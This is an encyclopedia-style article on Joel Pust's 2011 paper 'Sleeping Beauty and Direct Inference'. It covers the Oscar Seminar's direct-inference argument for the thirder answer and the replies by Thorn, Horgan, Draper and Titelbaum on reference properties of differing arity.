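# Pust's "Sleeping Beauty and Direct Inference" and the dispute over thirder arguments

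## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the direct-inference argument for one third

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a person has to judge how likely it is that a coin landed heads when she does not know what day it is. Most philosophers who have written on it defend one of two answers, 1/3 or 1/2. "Sleeping Beauty and Direct Inference", a four-page paper that Joel Pust of the University of Delaware published in the journal *Analysis* in 2011, concerns an argument for 1/3. A group of philosophers at the University of Arizona, writing together as the Oscar Seminar, had published that argument in the same journal three years earlier. They argued that 1/3 follows from the known probabilities of coin tosses and an old rule for applying such probabilities to single cases. Pust replied that reasoning of the same kind supports 1/2 equally well.

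### The puzzle and its standard answers

Most later writers start from the version of the puzzle in Elga's (2000) *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. In the usual telling, researchers tell Beauty on Sunday everything they will do. They will put her to sleep, wake her briefly on Monday, and send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. They will let her sleep through Tuesday if a fair coin lands heads and wake her again that day if it lands tails. The Tuesday waking would feel exactly like Monday's. When Beauty wakes, what should be her credence in heads, meaning her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1?

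The philosopher Robert Stalnaker named the problem after encountering examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The case is awkward because Beauty is unsure both what the world is like (how did the coin land?) and where she is in it (is today Monday or Tuesday?). A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, and philosophers disagree about how such beliefs should affect ordinary beliefs.

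Elga begins with two quick answers. The first is that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing by waking. The second is that her credence on any waking should be 1/3, because over many runs of the experiment about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Much of the later literature is about whether Beauty should go by the frequency of heads among experiments or among wakings.

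Elga's own argument for 1/3 compares the situations Beauty could be in when she wakes, rather than relying on long-run frequencies. There are three: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), and tails and Tuesday (T2). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, because the two wakings feel alike and belong to the same possible course of events. So T1 and T2 deserve equal credence. If she instead learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers could wait to toss the coin until after Monday's waking, in which case she would be predicting a future toss of a fair coin, and Elga thinks her credence should be the same whether they toss it before or after. So H1 and T1 also deserve equal credence. Since all three credences are equal and sum to 1, her credence in heads should be 1/3.

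David Lewis replied in 2001. He held that Beauty gets no evidence about the toss by waking, so heads stays at 1/2 and the two tails situations share the other half, a quarter each. When she learns that it is Monday she can strike out T2. What remains is 1/2 for H1 against 1/4 for T1, so heads rises to 2/3. Other halfers think that her credence should be 1/2 at every stage. Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, a later paper on a variant of the puzzle, set out the three positions by their credences in heads:

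| Stage | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double-halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row shows the problem each kind of halfer faces. A Lewisian halfer holds that when Beauty learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should be above 1/2, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. A double-halfer avoids this result, but must deny that conditionalization applies when Beauty learns what day it is. Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning something, one's new credence in a claim should equal one's old credence in it given the thing learned. If Beauty's credence in heads on waking is 1/2 and she gives Tuesday any credence, her credence in heads given Monday is above 1/2, so the rule would require her to favor heads on learning it is Monday. Bostrom (2007),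 in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, proposed an early double-halfer view as a hybrid of the 1/2 and 1/3 views.

According to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), most published positions are thirder. Ackermans also lists Pust as a double-halfer, based on a 2012 paper.

### From kinds of things to single cases

Before 2008, most people in this debate argued as Bayesians, starting with Beauty's credences and asking how she should change them. The Oscar Seminar's *An Objectivist Argument for Thirdism* (2008) starts with objective probabilities instead. The seminar's sixteen members included John Pollock, who had built a theory of such probabilities; Paul Thorn, who later replied to Pust; and Terry Horgan, who had already argued for 1/3 by a different route.

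An indefinite probability, which the Seminar writes as "prob" in lower case, concerns a kind of thing. An example is the probability that a human baby is female. A single-case probability, written "PROB" in capitals, concerns a single claim, such as the claim that this baby is female. If a midwife examines the baby and finds a girl, the single-case probability becomes 1, but the indefinite probability does not change because it concerns human babies in general.

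The simplest theory identifies indefinite probabilities with actual proportions. But if someone tosses a coin once and then destroys it, its proportion of heads is 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair. Many theorists therefore count possible tosses as well as actual ones, and Karl Popper called the resulting probabilities "propensities". The Oscar Seminar takes no side, since its argument works in much the same way on any of these accounts.

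People need single-case probabilities to make practical decisions. An insurer, for example, has to set a price for a particular driver using statistics about kinds of driver. Direct inference is the step from a known indefinite probability to a single-case one. This step is difficult because every driver belongs to many kinds at once.

Suppose an insurer knows that 5 per cent of drivers make a claim in a given year, and that 12 per cent of drivers under 25 do. A 22-year-old applicant belongs to both groups. Hans Reichenbach, who pioneered the theory of direct inference, said to use the logically strongest reference property that one knows the thing to have and for which one knows the probability. The reference property is whatever follows "given" in an indefinite probability, here "given a driver" or "given a driver under 25". One property is logically stronger than another when anything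 that has the first must have the second, but not vice versa. Being a driver under 25 is stronger than being a driver, so the insurer should set the probability that the applicant will make a claim at 12 per cent.

This is Reichenbach's principle, which is based on the idea that one should use as much of one's relevant knowledge as the statistics allow. The figure of 5 per cent is still true, but an inference from it leaves out the applicant's age, which the other inference uses. Thorn (2011), in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity*, follows Pollock in saying that the inference from the stronger property undercuts the inference from the weaker one. Under the second half of the rule, if the applicant also plays the cello but nobody has figures for young drivers who do, the insurer has to stay at 12 per cent.

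Sometimes neither property is stronger than the other. Suppose the applicant is also a nurse, 3 per cent of drivers who are nurses make a claim, and there are no figures for nurses under 25. Neither being a nurse nor being under 25 guarantees the other. As Pust explains it, Reichenbach's advice for such cases is not to settle on any probability by direct inference. The inferences to 3 per cent and 12 per cent rebut each other because they are equally good and their conclusions conflict. The insurer may still have some other ground for choosing a figure.

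Theorists since Reichenbach have qualified the principle. Some qualifications limit the preference for stronger properties to exclude artificial ones that give no sound basis for prediction. Thorn notes that many recent accounts still keep a version of the principle, and the argument about Beauty requires only the plain version.

### The derivation

The Oscar Seminar's version of the problem differs slightly from Elga's. The experimenters toss the coin on Monday morning, just before they wake Beauty, and she wakes again on Tuesday whichever way it lands. They erase her memories of Monday only if the coin lands tails, so after heads she remembers Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. Beauty considers her question after waking with no memory of an earlier awakening.

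Call one complete run of the experiment a scenario, and let it last 72 hours, from Sunday to Tuesday. The first indefinite probability covers any time in any scenario, taken together with that scenario's toss:

(1) prob(heads, given a time in a scenario and the toss in that scenario) = 1/2.

That follows from the coin's fairness. On Sunday Beauty knows that the present moment is a time in her own scenario, and that a certain toss belongs to that scenario. She knows nothing more specific that would give a different figure. So by direct inference she sets PROB(heads) at 1/2, a value everyone accepts.

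Once awake, Beauty knows more about the present moment. Even without a clock, she can estimate that she woke, say, between ten and eleven minutes ago. Let d be the width of that window in hours (here one minute, or 1/60 of an hour). The present moment then fits a description that most moments in a scenario do not: Beauty woke between ten and eleven minutes before it, and on waking she remembered no earlier awakening.

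Now pick a time at random from the 72 hours, with every moment as likely as any other. After heads, Beauty has only one awakening without a memory of an earlier one, namely Monday's, so the times that fit the description form a single stretch of width d. After tails she has two such awakenings, and the fitting times form two stretches of width d. This gives:

prob(the time fits, given heads) = d/72

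prob(the time fits, given tails) = 2d/72

Bayes's theorem is the standard formula for getting from the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Heads and tails each start at 1/2, by (1), so:

prob(heads, given that the time fits) = (1/2 × d/72) / (1/2 × d/72 + 1/2 × 2d/72) = 1/3

In full, the result is:

(2) prob(heads, given a time in a scenario, the toss in that scenario, and a recent awakening with no memory of an earlier one) = 1/3.

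Both d and 72 cancel, so the result doesn't depend on how good Beauty's sense of time is or how long the experiment lasts. With the one-minute window, each scenario contains 4,320 minutes, of which one fits the description after heads and two fit after tails. A thousand heads scenarios and a thousand tails scenarios therefore contain 3,000 minutes that fit, 1,000 of them in heads scenarios.

Everything that satisfies the reference property in (2) also satisfies the one in (1), but (2) also includes the fact about the recent awakening, which Beauty now knows holds of the present moment. By Reichenbach's principle, she should therefore base her direct inference on (2). This undercuts the inference from (1) and gives PROB(heads) = 1/3.

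The same arithmetic gives the rest of the thirder's column in the table. Once the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday, only Monday's moments count. There is then one stretch of width d if the coin landed heads and one if it landed tails, so the probability of heads goes back to 1/2.

On this account, Beauty changes her mind because she has learned a fact about the present moment. This is compatible with Elga's statement that she receives no new information, because by that phrase he meant evidence that rules out some way the world might be. What Beauty learns rules out none, since she was certain all along that there would be such an awakening.

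The Seminar's Beauty wakes on Tuesday after heads, and Cian Dorr had made a similar change to the story in 2002. In his variant, as Ackermans describes it, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but after heads the amnesia drug is weak and her memory of Monday returns after a minute. Dorr later admitted, in *A challenge for halfers*, that he had "sneakily changed the story". Critics replied that the change matters and the variant can't fairly replace the original, because Dorr's Beauty can find out on Tuesday that the coin landed heads, while the original Beauty sleeps through that day and learns nothing.

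One could raise the same objection to the Seminar, but it would have little force. The Tuesday waking after heads does not affect the calculation, because Beauty remembers Monday then and the moment does not fit the description. If she slept through that Tuesday instead, as in Elga's story, there would still be one stretch that fits the description after heads and two after tails.

### A biased coin

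The Oscar Seminar then lets the coin be biased, with a probability a of landing heads. The two stretches after tails and the one after heads are as before, and only the starting probabilities change:

prob(heads, given that the time fits) = (a × d/72) / (a × d/72 + (1 − a) × 2d/72) = a/(2 − a)

A fair coin gives 1/3 again. A coin with a = 2/3 gives 1/2, because tails is half as likely as heads but supplies twice as many fitting moments. Halfers who think that Beauty learns nothing about the toss by waking would instead leave her credence in heads at 2/3.

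The Seminar posed the biased coin as a challenge, doubting that other arguments in the literature could handle the case as well as its own. Elga's argument also handles it. The first step still gives T1 and T2 equal credence. In the second step, Beauty's credence in heads on learning that it is Monday is now a, so the ratio of her credence in H1 to her credence in T1 is a to 1 − a. Her credence in H1 is therefore a/(a + 2(1 − a)), which is again a/(2 − a). So the formula is a reasonable check on any argument for 1/3, but it is no reason to prefer the objectivist argument to Elga's.

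### Treating "now" as a random time

Most of the derivation is arithmetic or follows from the description of the experiment. The exception is the uniform distribution over times, which the Oscar Seminar introduces in half a sentence. Beauty lives through the whole 72 hours, and when she wonders about the coin she is at one point in them, which no random process selected. To reason from (2), she has to treat "now" as if it had been drawn at random from the times in the scenario and she had then learned that it fits the description.

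The argument can put heads below 1/2 even if the moments are not weighted equally. Suppose a moment in Tuesday's stretch counts w times as much as a moment in Monday's. The fitting moments then weigh 1 after heads and 1 + w after tails, so heads gets 1/(2 + w). That is 1/3 when w is 1, 0.4 when w is 1/2, and below 1/2 whenever w is greater than 0. Getting exactly 1/3 requires equal weights, just as it requires equal credences in T1 and T2 in Elga's argument.

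The argument depends more on drawing from the same 72 hours however the coin lands. If one drew only from the moments that fit the description, every draw would fit whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the fit would be no evidence about the coin and the probability of heads would stay at 1/2. A Lewisian halfer can say that this is the better model of Beauty's position, since she was never going to ask her question at some other time. The Seminar does not argue against drawing only from those moments.

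However, the insurer did not select its applicant at random either, and the inference to 12 per cent still seemed sound. Isaac Levi's theory of direct inference requires random selection, but most objectivists find that requirement too strict. If they are right, Beauty can apply (2) even though the present moment was not randomly selected. She needs only to know that (2) is true, that it covers the present moment, and that she has no better or equally good information supporting a different probability.

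The published objections concern the last of these conditions. Pust's 2011 paper does not contest (2) but offers a rival direct inference to 1/2. Draper (2017), in *Even for objectivists, sleeping beauty isn’t so simple*, does not contest (2) either, but calls the Seminar's argument unsound on a different ground from Pust's.

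## Pust's objection and the question of which information is stronger

Pust accepts (2), and accepts that Beauty could reason from it to 1/3. His objection is that when she wakes she also knows a simpler probability:

(3) prob(heads, given the toss in a scenario) = 1/2.

Like (1), this follows from the coin's fairness, and it differs from (1) only in leaving out the time. Pust argues that Beauty can reason from (3) to 1/2 just as well as from (2) to 1/3, so direct inference supports neither answer.

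### Pairs and triples

Dropping the time from (1) changes what the probability is about, even though the time has no bearing on how a fair coin lands. A property's arity is the number of things it applies to at once. Being a coin has an arity of one. Being the toss in a scenario has an arity of two, because it relates a toss to a scenario, so the reference property in (3) applies to pairs. The reference properties in (1) and (2) apply to triples, each made up of a time, a scenario and a toss.

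Once awake, Beauty knows that her own scenario and its toss form a pair covered by (3), which gives 1/2. She also knows that the same scenario and toss, together with the present moment, form a triple covered by (2), which gives 1/3.

Which figure Beauty should use depends on how one extends Reichenbach's principle, which is usually stated for properties of single things. In the passages Thorn quotes, Pust takes the underlying idea to be that one should consider all the properties one knows an object to have. He extends the principle accordingly, so that to judge something about a given pair or triple, one should use the strongest reference property one knows that very pair or triple to have.

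This rule still ranks (2) above (1), as the Seminar said, because both concern the same triple. But it does not rank (2) against (3). Neither inference undercuts the other, but each rebuts the other because their conclusions conflict. Reichenbach's advice for such cases implies that Beauty should not base any credence in heads on direct inference.

Pust does not conclude from this that Beauty's credence should be 1/2. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, notes that Pust appears to reject direct inference as a basis for the halfer view and to prefer an argument about how credences should change over time. If Pust is right about (3), that does not affect other arguments for the thirder view, such as Elga's.

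The obvious way to put Beauty's new information into a property of the pair does not remove the Seminar's difficulty, because the probability of heads is still 1/2. The property is that of being the toss in a scenario in which Beauty wakes, at some time, with no memory of an earlier awakening. This is more specific than the property in (3), but Beauty has such an awakening on Monday however the coin lands. In a thousand heads scenarios and a thousand tails scenarios, all 2,000 tosses therefore have the property, and 1,000 of them landed heads.

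Replacing "at some time" with "just before now" does not help. If today is Monday, the coin landed heads in half of the scenarios running alongside Beauty's in which she has just had such an awakening. If today is Tuesday, it landed heads in none of them, because after heads she remembers Monday. Beauty does not know what day it is, so she does not know which probability to use. She gets a probability she knows, 1/3, only when the time is a separate member of the triple and can vary. She is then counting moments, and a tails toss has twice as many fitting moments as a heads toss.

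### Thorn's reply and the film that Pat saw

Thorn replied in *Analysis* later in 2011. He calls Pust's argument "a bit quick". Pust shows that one rule fails to rank (2) against (3), and concludes that nothing ranks them. To support that conclusion, Pust would have to show that no plausible rule ranks them.

Thorn also points out that existing theories of direct inference favour the logically stronger reference property, whatever its arity. His examples are Pollock's *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* and a later book by Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng. Pust cites Pollock's book in *Sleeping Beauty and direct inference* (2011), but Pollock does not discuss the point, so readers have to derive the preference from two of his principles.

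Ackermans makes a similar complaint about a later argument of Pust's, saying that perhaps only one of two conflicting direct inferences is faulty. But Ackermans grants that thirders and halfers both have a problem until someone gives a reason for faulting one inference and not the other. Thorn therefore needs a reason for preferring (2), and he offers one.

The reason is that (2) includes more of what Beauty knows about the toss. Both (2) and (3) include her knowledge that it is the toss in her scenario, but (2) adds that the toss belongs to a triple whose time falls shortly after an awakening of the relevant kind. The Oscar Seminar had read Reichenbach's principle in much the same way, as being about how much relevant information an inference uses. Pust reads it as being about the properties of one particular object, pair or triple.

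Thorn defines logical strength for a property P of n things and a property Q of m things, where n is at least as large as m. P is logically stronger than Q if it follows logically from n things having P that the first m of them have Q. A direct inference from the stronger property then undercuts one from the weaker.

His best argument for a rule of this kind is an example that has nothing to do with memory loss. A cinema called the Loft showed two films on 1 March 2011, a comedy and a documentary. A hundred people went, 90 to the comedy and 10 to the documentary. Two indefinite probabilities follow:

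prob(documentary, given a film shown at the Loft that day) = 1/2

prob(documentary, given a film shown at the Loft that day and a person who went to it) = 10/100 = 1/10

Now suppose we learn that someone called Pat went to the Loft that day, and we know nothing about Pat's tastes. The probability that Pat saw the documentary is clearly 1/10. Anyone who gave a probability of 1/2 for each of the hundred people would expect 50 of them to have seen the documentary, when only 10 did.

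Pust's rule does not give this answer. The figure of 1/2 is based on a property of single films, and the figure of 1/10 is based on a property that relates a film to a person. Because the two properties differ in arity, the rule does not rank them, and the two inferences rebut each other. Treating Pat's visit as a property of the film does not help. Both films have the property of being a film that somebody went to, so the probability stays at 1/2. The same thing happened with the scenario in which Beauty wakes "at some time".

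Pust's rule is too narrow even where the arities match, because it ranks only inferences about the same object. Suppose we ask about Pat instead of the film. One in ten of the people who went to the Loft saw the documentary, so a direct inference about Pat gives 1/10 without any pairs. But the rule does not rank this inference against the one about the film, which would still rebut it.

Pust could accept that 1/10 is correct and say that something other than direct inference justifies it, but that is hard to believe when the use of statistics is so ordinary. If direct inference can't justify moving from "90 of the hundred saw the comedy" to a view about what Pat saw, it is of little use to insurers either. Thorn has the stronger argument on the general question of whether properties of different arity can ever compete.

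### Whether "now" is like "Pat"

Thorn still has to show that the present moment is related to Beauty's toss as Pat is to the film. The two cases are obviously similar in that Pat is one of a hundred people about whom we know only that they went, and the present moment is one of many that fit Beauty's description.

But both films ran that day, and all hundred people were there. Beauty's coin landed only one way, so her heads moments and her tails moments can't both exist. A closer comparison would be a cinema that tosses a fair coin to choose one film for the evening, and draws 90 people if it shows the comedy and 10 if it shows the documentary.

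Suppose Pat lives in a town of 1,000 people, and a neighbour who knows nothing of Pat's tastes learns that Pat went. The chance of Pat's going was 9 per cent if the comedy was on and 1 per cent if the documentary was. The neighbour should therefore set the probability of the documentary at:

(1/2 × 0.01) / (1/2 × 0.01 + 1/2 × 0.09) = 1/10

A stranger telephones the cinema, asks for the name of anyone in the audience and hears "Pat". The stranger would have heard some name whichever film was on, so the stranger's probability for the documentary stays at 1/2. Both of them know that Pat went, but they should assign different probabilities to the documentary because they learned this in different ways.

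Thorn's rule can allow for this. The stranger has a better reference property to use, because being the person whose name the cinema gave out is a stronger property than being someone who went, and there is one such person every evening. It is difficult to say whether Beauty resembles the neighbour or the stranger. The Seminar draws from all 72 hours and so in effect treats her as the neighbour, while a halfer who draws only from the moments that fit treats her as the stranger.

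Neither comparison matches Beauty's situation exactly. The neighbour had Pat in mind before learning anything about that evening, whereas Beauty did not pick out the present moment in advance. The stranger calls once whichever film is showing, but Beauty asks her question once after heads and twice after tails. If the stranger called twice on comedy nights and once on documentary nights, and forgot each call afterwards, the case would recreate the original puzzle.

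So the cinema example is good evidence for a rule that compares properties of different arity, but much weaker evidence that Beauty's answer is 1/3, because someone can accept 1/10 for Pat without taking a side on how to treat "now".

### Repairing the definition

Thorn's definition also needs work. It compares only the first members of the larger group with the members of the smaller one, so the order in which one lists them affects which information counts as stronger, and it should not. Thorn lists Beauty's triple as the present moment, the scenario and the toss, and her pair as the toss and the scenario. If we take the definition literally, the result then depends on whether the present moment is the toss in the scenario, which it isn't. If one lists the triple as toss, scenario and time, the definition gives the result Thorn wants.

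Another fault is that the definition doesn't require the relation to run only one way. Anything that has a property has that property, so every property counts as logically stronger than itself. Two logically equivalent properties each count as stronger than the other, which would let two inferences with the same content undercut each other.

In *Even for objectivists, sleeping beauty isn't so simple*, Draper looked for an objection to the Seminar that Thorn's points would not defeat, rather than defending Pust. The thirders later improved the definition.

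In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn adds the missing one-way condition. He admits that the new definition still fails to cover some cases. Being taller than Bob seems more specific than the relation of one person's being taller than another, but the definition does not rank them. Thorn considers this harmless because one can always restate the property as a relation, in this case that one person is taller than another and the other is Bob. The definition does rank this relation as more specific than the plain one, and using it leads to the same conclusions as using the property.

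Horgan, another former member of the Seminar, offers a fuller repair in *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019). He first matches the places in the two properties, comparing toss with toss and scenario with scenario regardless of their order. One property entails another if any things that have the first must include matching things that have the second. The first is logically stronger if it entails the second but the second does not entail the first.

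On this definition, (2) is stronger than (3). Any time, scenario and toss that fit (2) include a toss and scenario that fit (3), but the reverse does not hold. Beauty's toss and scenario fit (3), but adding three o'clock on Monday morning, when she is asleep, gives a triple that does not fit (2). The inference from (2) therefore undercuts the inference from (3). Horgan likewise concludes from his definition that the Seminar's argument conforms to Reichenbach's principle after all.

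Horgan's definition gives a sensible way to compare the strength of properties that differ in arity. In *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, Pust mentions Horgan's paper in a note, as a reply to Draper, but does not discuss the definition. He still maintains that a property of pairs cannot be stronger or weaker than a property of individuals. If he means that nobody can define such a relation, he is wrong, because Horgan has defined one. But he may mean that Reichenbach's principle gives no reason to follow the relation Horgan defines, and a definition cannot settle that.

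His caution has some merit. When the insurer moves from drivers in general to drivers under 25, most drivers drop out of the calculation, and those who remain resemble the applicant more closely. But when Beauty moves from (3) to (2), every toss in the 2,000 scenarios remains, and the only change is that each tails toss counts twice as much as each heads toss. One can therefore accept Reichenbach's reason for preferring the narrower group of drivers without accepting that Beauty should weight tosses by how many waking moments follow them.

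But the same is true at the Loft. Taking account of who went to which film eliminates neither film. The comedy counts 90 times and the documentary 10, and this weighting is clearly right. So Pust can't object to weighting as such. He needs a reason why it is right for Pat and wrong for the present moment. A difference in arity doesn't provide one, because both cases involve such a difference.

A rule based on one-way entailment is therefore best seen as a rival to Pust's rule, and a better one, since it gives the right answer about Pat while Pust's gives none. But it does not refute the idea behind Pust's rule, that one should compare what one knows about the same thing, or show that the present moment belongs in the comparison.

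### If nothing ranks the two inferences

Suppose Pust is right and (2) and (3) are on a level. His conclusion that direct inference then gives Beauty no credence at all depends on Reichenbach's advice about conflicts, and in *A Formal Solution* Thorn rejects that advice as well. He argues that one can often combine the conflicting figures. If they are p and q, his formula is:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

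Thorn's example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor of an apartment building. In the building, 60 per cent of residents with south-facing flats own cars, and 40 per cent of all third-floor residents do. The figure for residents in both groups is unknown. The formula gives a probability of 50 per cent that Robert owns a car, which seems sensible.

For Beauty's values of 1/3 and 1/2, the formula gives 1/3. This matches the thirder's answer only because 1/2 favours neither side in the formula, so the result is whatever the other value is. If the coin is instead biased to land heads two times in three, (2) gives 1/2 and the counterpart of (3) gives 2/3, so the formula gives 2/3, which is the halfer's answer.

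The formula also goes wrong in ordinary cases. For the insurer's applicant, who is both a nurse and under 25, the two figures were 3 per cent and 12 per cent. The formula combines them into about 0.4 per cent, far below both figures and below the 5 per cent of all drivers who make a claim. As it stands, the formula does not resolve the conflict for either side, and a thirder who wants to reach 1/3 by direct inference still has to show that (2) takes priority over (3).

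## Further conflicts between direct inferences: an unknown day and a second coin toss

Thorn and Horgan prefer (2) to (3) because (2)'s reference property is logically stronger. Kaila Draper found a direct inference to 1/2 whose reference property is stronger still, so anyone who relies on their rule has to address it.

### This time on Monday

Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty at the same hour on both days. She does not know what day it is, but she can refer to "this time on Monday", meaning the moment on Monday with the same clock time as now. That moment is the present if today is Monday, and exactly 24 hours ago if today is Tuesday. Either way, Beauty knows that she had woken shortly before it with no memory of an earlier awakening, because that happens on Monday however the coin lands.

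So this moment meets every condition in (2), and it is also on Monday. That allows Beauty to use another probability:

(4) prob(heads, given a time in a scenario, the toss in that scenario, a recent awakening with no memory of an earlier one, and that the time is on Monday) = 1/2.

Thirders already accept this figure for a Beauty who has learned that it is Monday, but here nobody has told her anything. The reference properties in (2) and (4) both relate three things, so the objection in *Even for objectivists, sleeping beauty isn’t so simple* does not depend on how one settles the dispute over arity. If the stronger property always takes precedence, (4) undercuts (2) and Beauty should return to a credence of 1/2.

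Horgan answers that "this time on Monday is on Monday" is trivially true. Beauty can know it without knowing anything about her situation, so it adds nothing to her evidence. He therefore amends Reichenbach's principle so that a reference property gets no priority for being stronger when the extra strength comes only from trivial knowledge of this kind.

The Loft cinema example shows that the rule needs something like this amendment whether or not it helps the thirder. Each of the two films had one person who was first in to see it. The film Pat saw and the first person in to see it together have the property of being a film and the first person in to see it. This is stronger than the property of being a film and a person who went to it. Only two pairs have the stronger property, one for each film, so it gives a probability of 1/2 that Pat saw the documentary. The weaker property gives the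 right answer, 1/10. Without an amendment, the rule would favor the stronger property and give the wrong answer.

The inference went wrong because the first person in to see Pat's film was first by definition, whichever film it was. Beauty's "this time on Monday" is also on Monday by definition. Horgan's amendment therefore has good support from a case without amnesia, and it rules out (4).

It does not undermine (2), because the meaning of "now" does not guarantee that Beauty has just woken with no memory of an earlier awakening. A halfer could reply that she learns as little about the coin from this fact as from the other, but that is the old disagreement about whether to treat "now" as a random time, and (4) adds nothing to it.

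### Draper's change of mind

By 2021 Draper had come to accept 1/3 and supported it with her own direct inference, which uses expected indefinite probabilities. Someone who does not know an indefinite probability can average the values it might have, weighting each by how likely it is. If the insurer thinks that the missing figure for nurses under 25 is equally likely to be 4 or 8 per cent, the expected figure is 6 per cent. Draper relies heavily on Thorn's work to argue that such figures are a sound basis for direct inference.

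She combines this with Reichenbach's preference for the stronger property, which she calls subproperty defeat. Her definition of "stronger" is narrower than Thorn's, so whatever is stronger by her definition is also stronger by his. He therefore has no reason to reject her rule, though he might want to extend it. Because her definition is narrower, her argument for 1/3 does not need the broader one that Thorn used against Pust.

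An expected figure might help with the scenarios running alongside Beauty's, where the probability of heads was 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Beauty can average the two without knowing which applies. If Monday is twice as likely as Tuesday, the result is:

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

Other weights give other answers, but the average is below 1/2 unless she is certain that it is Monday. Getting exactly 1/3 still requires a reason to make Monday twice as likely as Tuesday, and halfers will ask what that reason is.

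Draper also withdrew her earlier objection. The inference from (4) uses the fact that Beauty woke on Monday but omits the fact that she is awake today. Draper now thinks that adding this fact to the reference property yields a new inference that undercuts the old one. So she and Horgan agree, for different reasons, that (4) does not defeat the thirder.

Horgan questions her replacement because "today" picks out one particular day, and he is not sure it can appear in an indefinite probability. The Seminar's argument avoids this difficulty by letting the time vary and bringing in the present moment only at the last step.

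### Titelbaum's second toss

The other conflict comes from a variant of the puzzle that Michael Titelbaum published in 2012 as a challenge to double-halfers. The experimenters toss the coin on Monday afternoon, after Beauty's waking, to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. Titelbaum adds a second toss of the same fair coin on Tuesday, which happens whether or not she is awake and has no effect on her. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that today's toss will land heads?

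It seems obvious that Beauty's credence that today's toss lands heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair, nobody has tossed it yet, and she has no information about how it will land. That credence must also equal the sum of her credences in two cases: that today is Monday and Monday's toss lands heads, and that today is Tuesday and Tuesday's toss lands heads.

A thirder gives 1/3 to the first. The thirder also gives 1/3 to its being Tuesday, and half of that goes to heads on Tuesday's toss:

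1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2

A halfer gives 1/2 to the first. If the two days are equally likely after tails, Tuesday gets 1/4, and half of that again goes to heads:

1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8

The assumption about the two days affects only the size of the excess. A halfer who has a credence of just 0.02 in Tuesday still gets 0.51.

The two answers come from different ways of averaging over the four possible pairs of tosses, all equally likely:

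| Monday's toss | Tuesday's toss | Wakings | Wakings on a day whose toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 2 | 0 |

Counting every waking once gives 3 out of 6, or 1/2. Counting every experiment once means averaging the shares 1, 1, 1/2 and 0, which gives 5/8.

The thirder's agreement with the chance is not a lucky feature of fair coins, either. If both tosses have a probability a of landing heads, the thirder's credence in heads on Monday's toss is a/(2 − a), as before, and her credence that it is Tuesday is (1 − a)/(2 − a). Her credence that today's toss lands heads is then:

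a/(2 − a) + a × (1 − a)/(2 − a) = a

The result is awkward for any halfer, but especially for double-halfers, who gave up conditionalizing on the day to avoid favouring heads on a future toss of a fair coin. Titelbaum called the result "ridiculous" and "embarrassing". Pust mentions one halfer, Peter Lewis, who might reject the calculation because he allows a claim to be less probable than another claim that entails it. Allowing this is a large concession to make to avoid a probability of 5/8.

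### Pust's defence of the double-halfer

Pust agrees that double-halfers are committed to a credence above 1/2, but argues in defence that thirders have no better support for 1/2, at least from direct inference. He puts the point in terms of admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if someone who has it should still match their credence to the known chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should normally have a credence of 1/2 in heads, but not if they have seen how it landed, because that evidence is inadmissible.

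Titelbaum's intuition rests on the 1/2 chance that a fair toss lands heads, given that it occurs in a two-toss scenario on a day when Beauty is awake. Pust thinks it is too quick to object that chances do not apply to claims about "today" at all. He doubts that "today is Monday" has an objective chance, but someone who has lost track of time can still have a credence of 1/2 that the next toss of the fair coin in her hand will land heads.

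But Beauty also knows the chances of three outcomes for her scenario as a whole. With a chance of 1/2, she wakes only once and that day's toss lands heads. With a chance of 1/4, she wakes twice and the coin lands heads on one of those days and tails on the other. With a chance of 1/4, she wakes twice and it lands tails both times. Today's toss is certain to land heads in the first case and certain not to in the last. In the middle case it lands heads if today is Tuesday, which Pust considers plausibly as likely as not:

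1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/8

Pust argues that each body of evidence is inadmissible for the inference from the other. He says neither takes priority, because one inference uses a property that relates a toss to a scenario and the other uses a property of the scenario alone. So direct inference supports neither 1/2 nor 5/8, and a double-halfer breaks no generally accepted rule by choosing 5/8. Pust does not claim that a complete theory of direct inference would support 5/8.

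His defence does not extend to Lewisian halfers. The original puzzle has only one toss, and no defensible assignment of chances gives that toss a 2/3 probability of landing heads once Beauty knows that it is Monday. A double-halfer can therefore accept 5/8 in Titelbaum's variant and still reject Lewis's 2/3.

But the defence depends on the same view of arity as Pust's 2011 objection, and the Loft example counts against that view here too. If a property of pairs can be stronger than a property of single scenarios, Beauty can use the pairs to estimate how Monday's toss landed. Of the six wakings in the table, two belong to scenarios in which that toss landed heads, two to scenarios with tails and then heads, and two to scenarios with tails twice. Each of Pust's three outcomes then gets 1/3 instead of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the same calculation gives 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, so the two routes no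 longer conflict.

### Whether only one inference fails

Ackermans attacks the defence without relying on arity. Whether evidence is admissible depends on the particular claim and its chance, and Pust's two routes apply chances to different claims, one about today's toss and the other about the outcome of the whole scenario. A conflict between the routes shows that at least one has failed, but not that both have.

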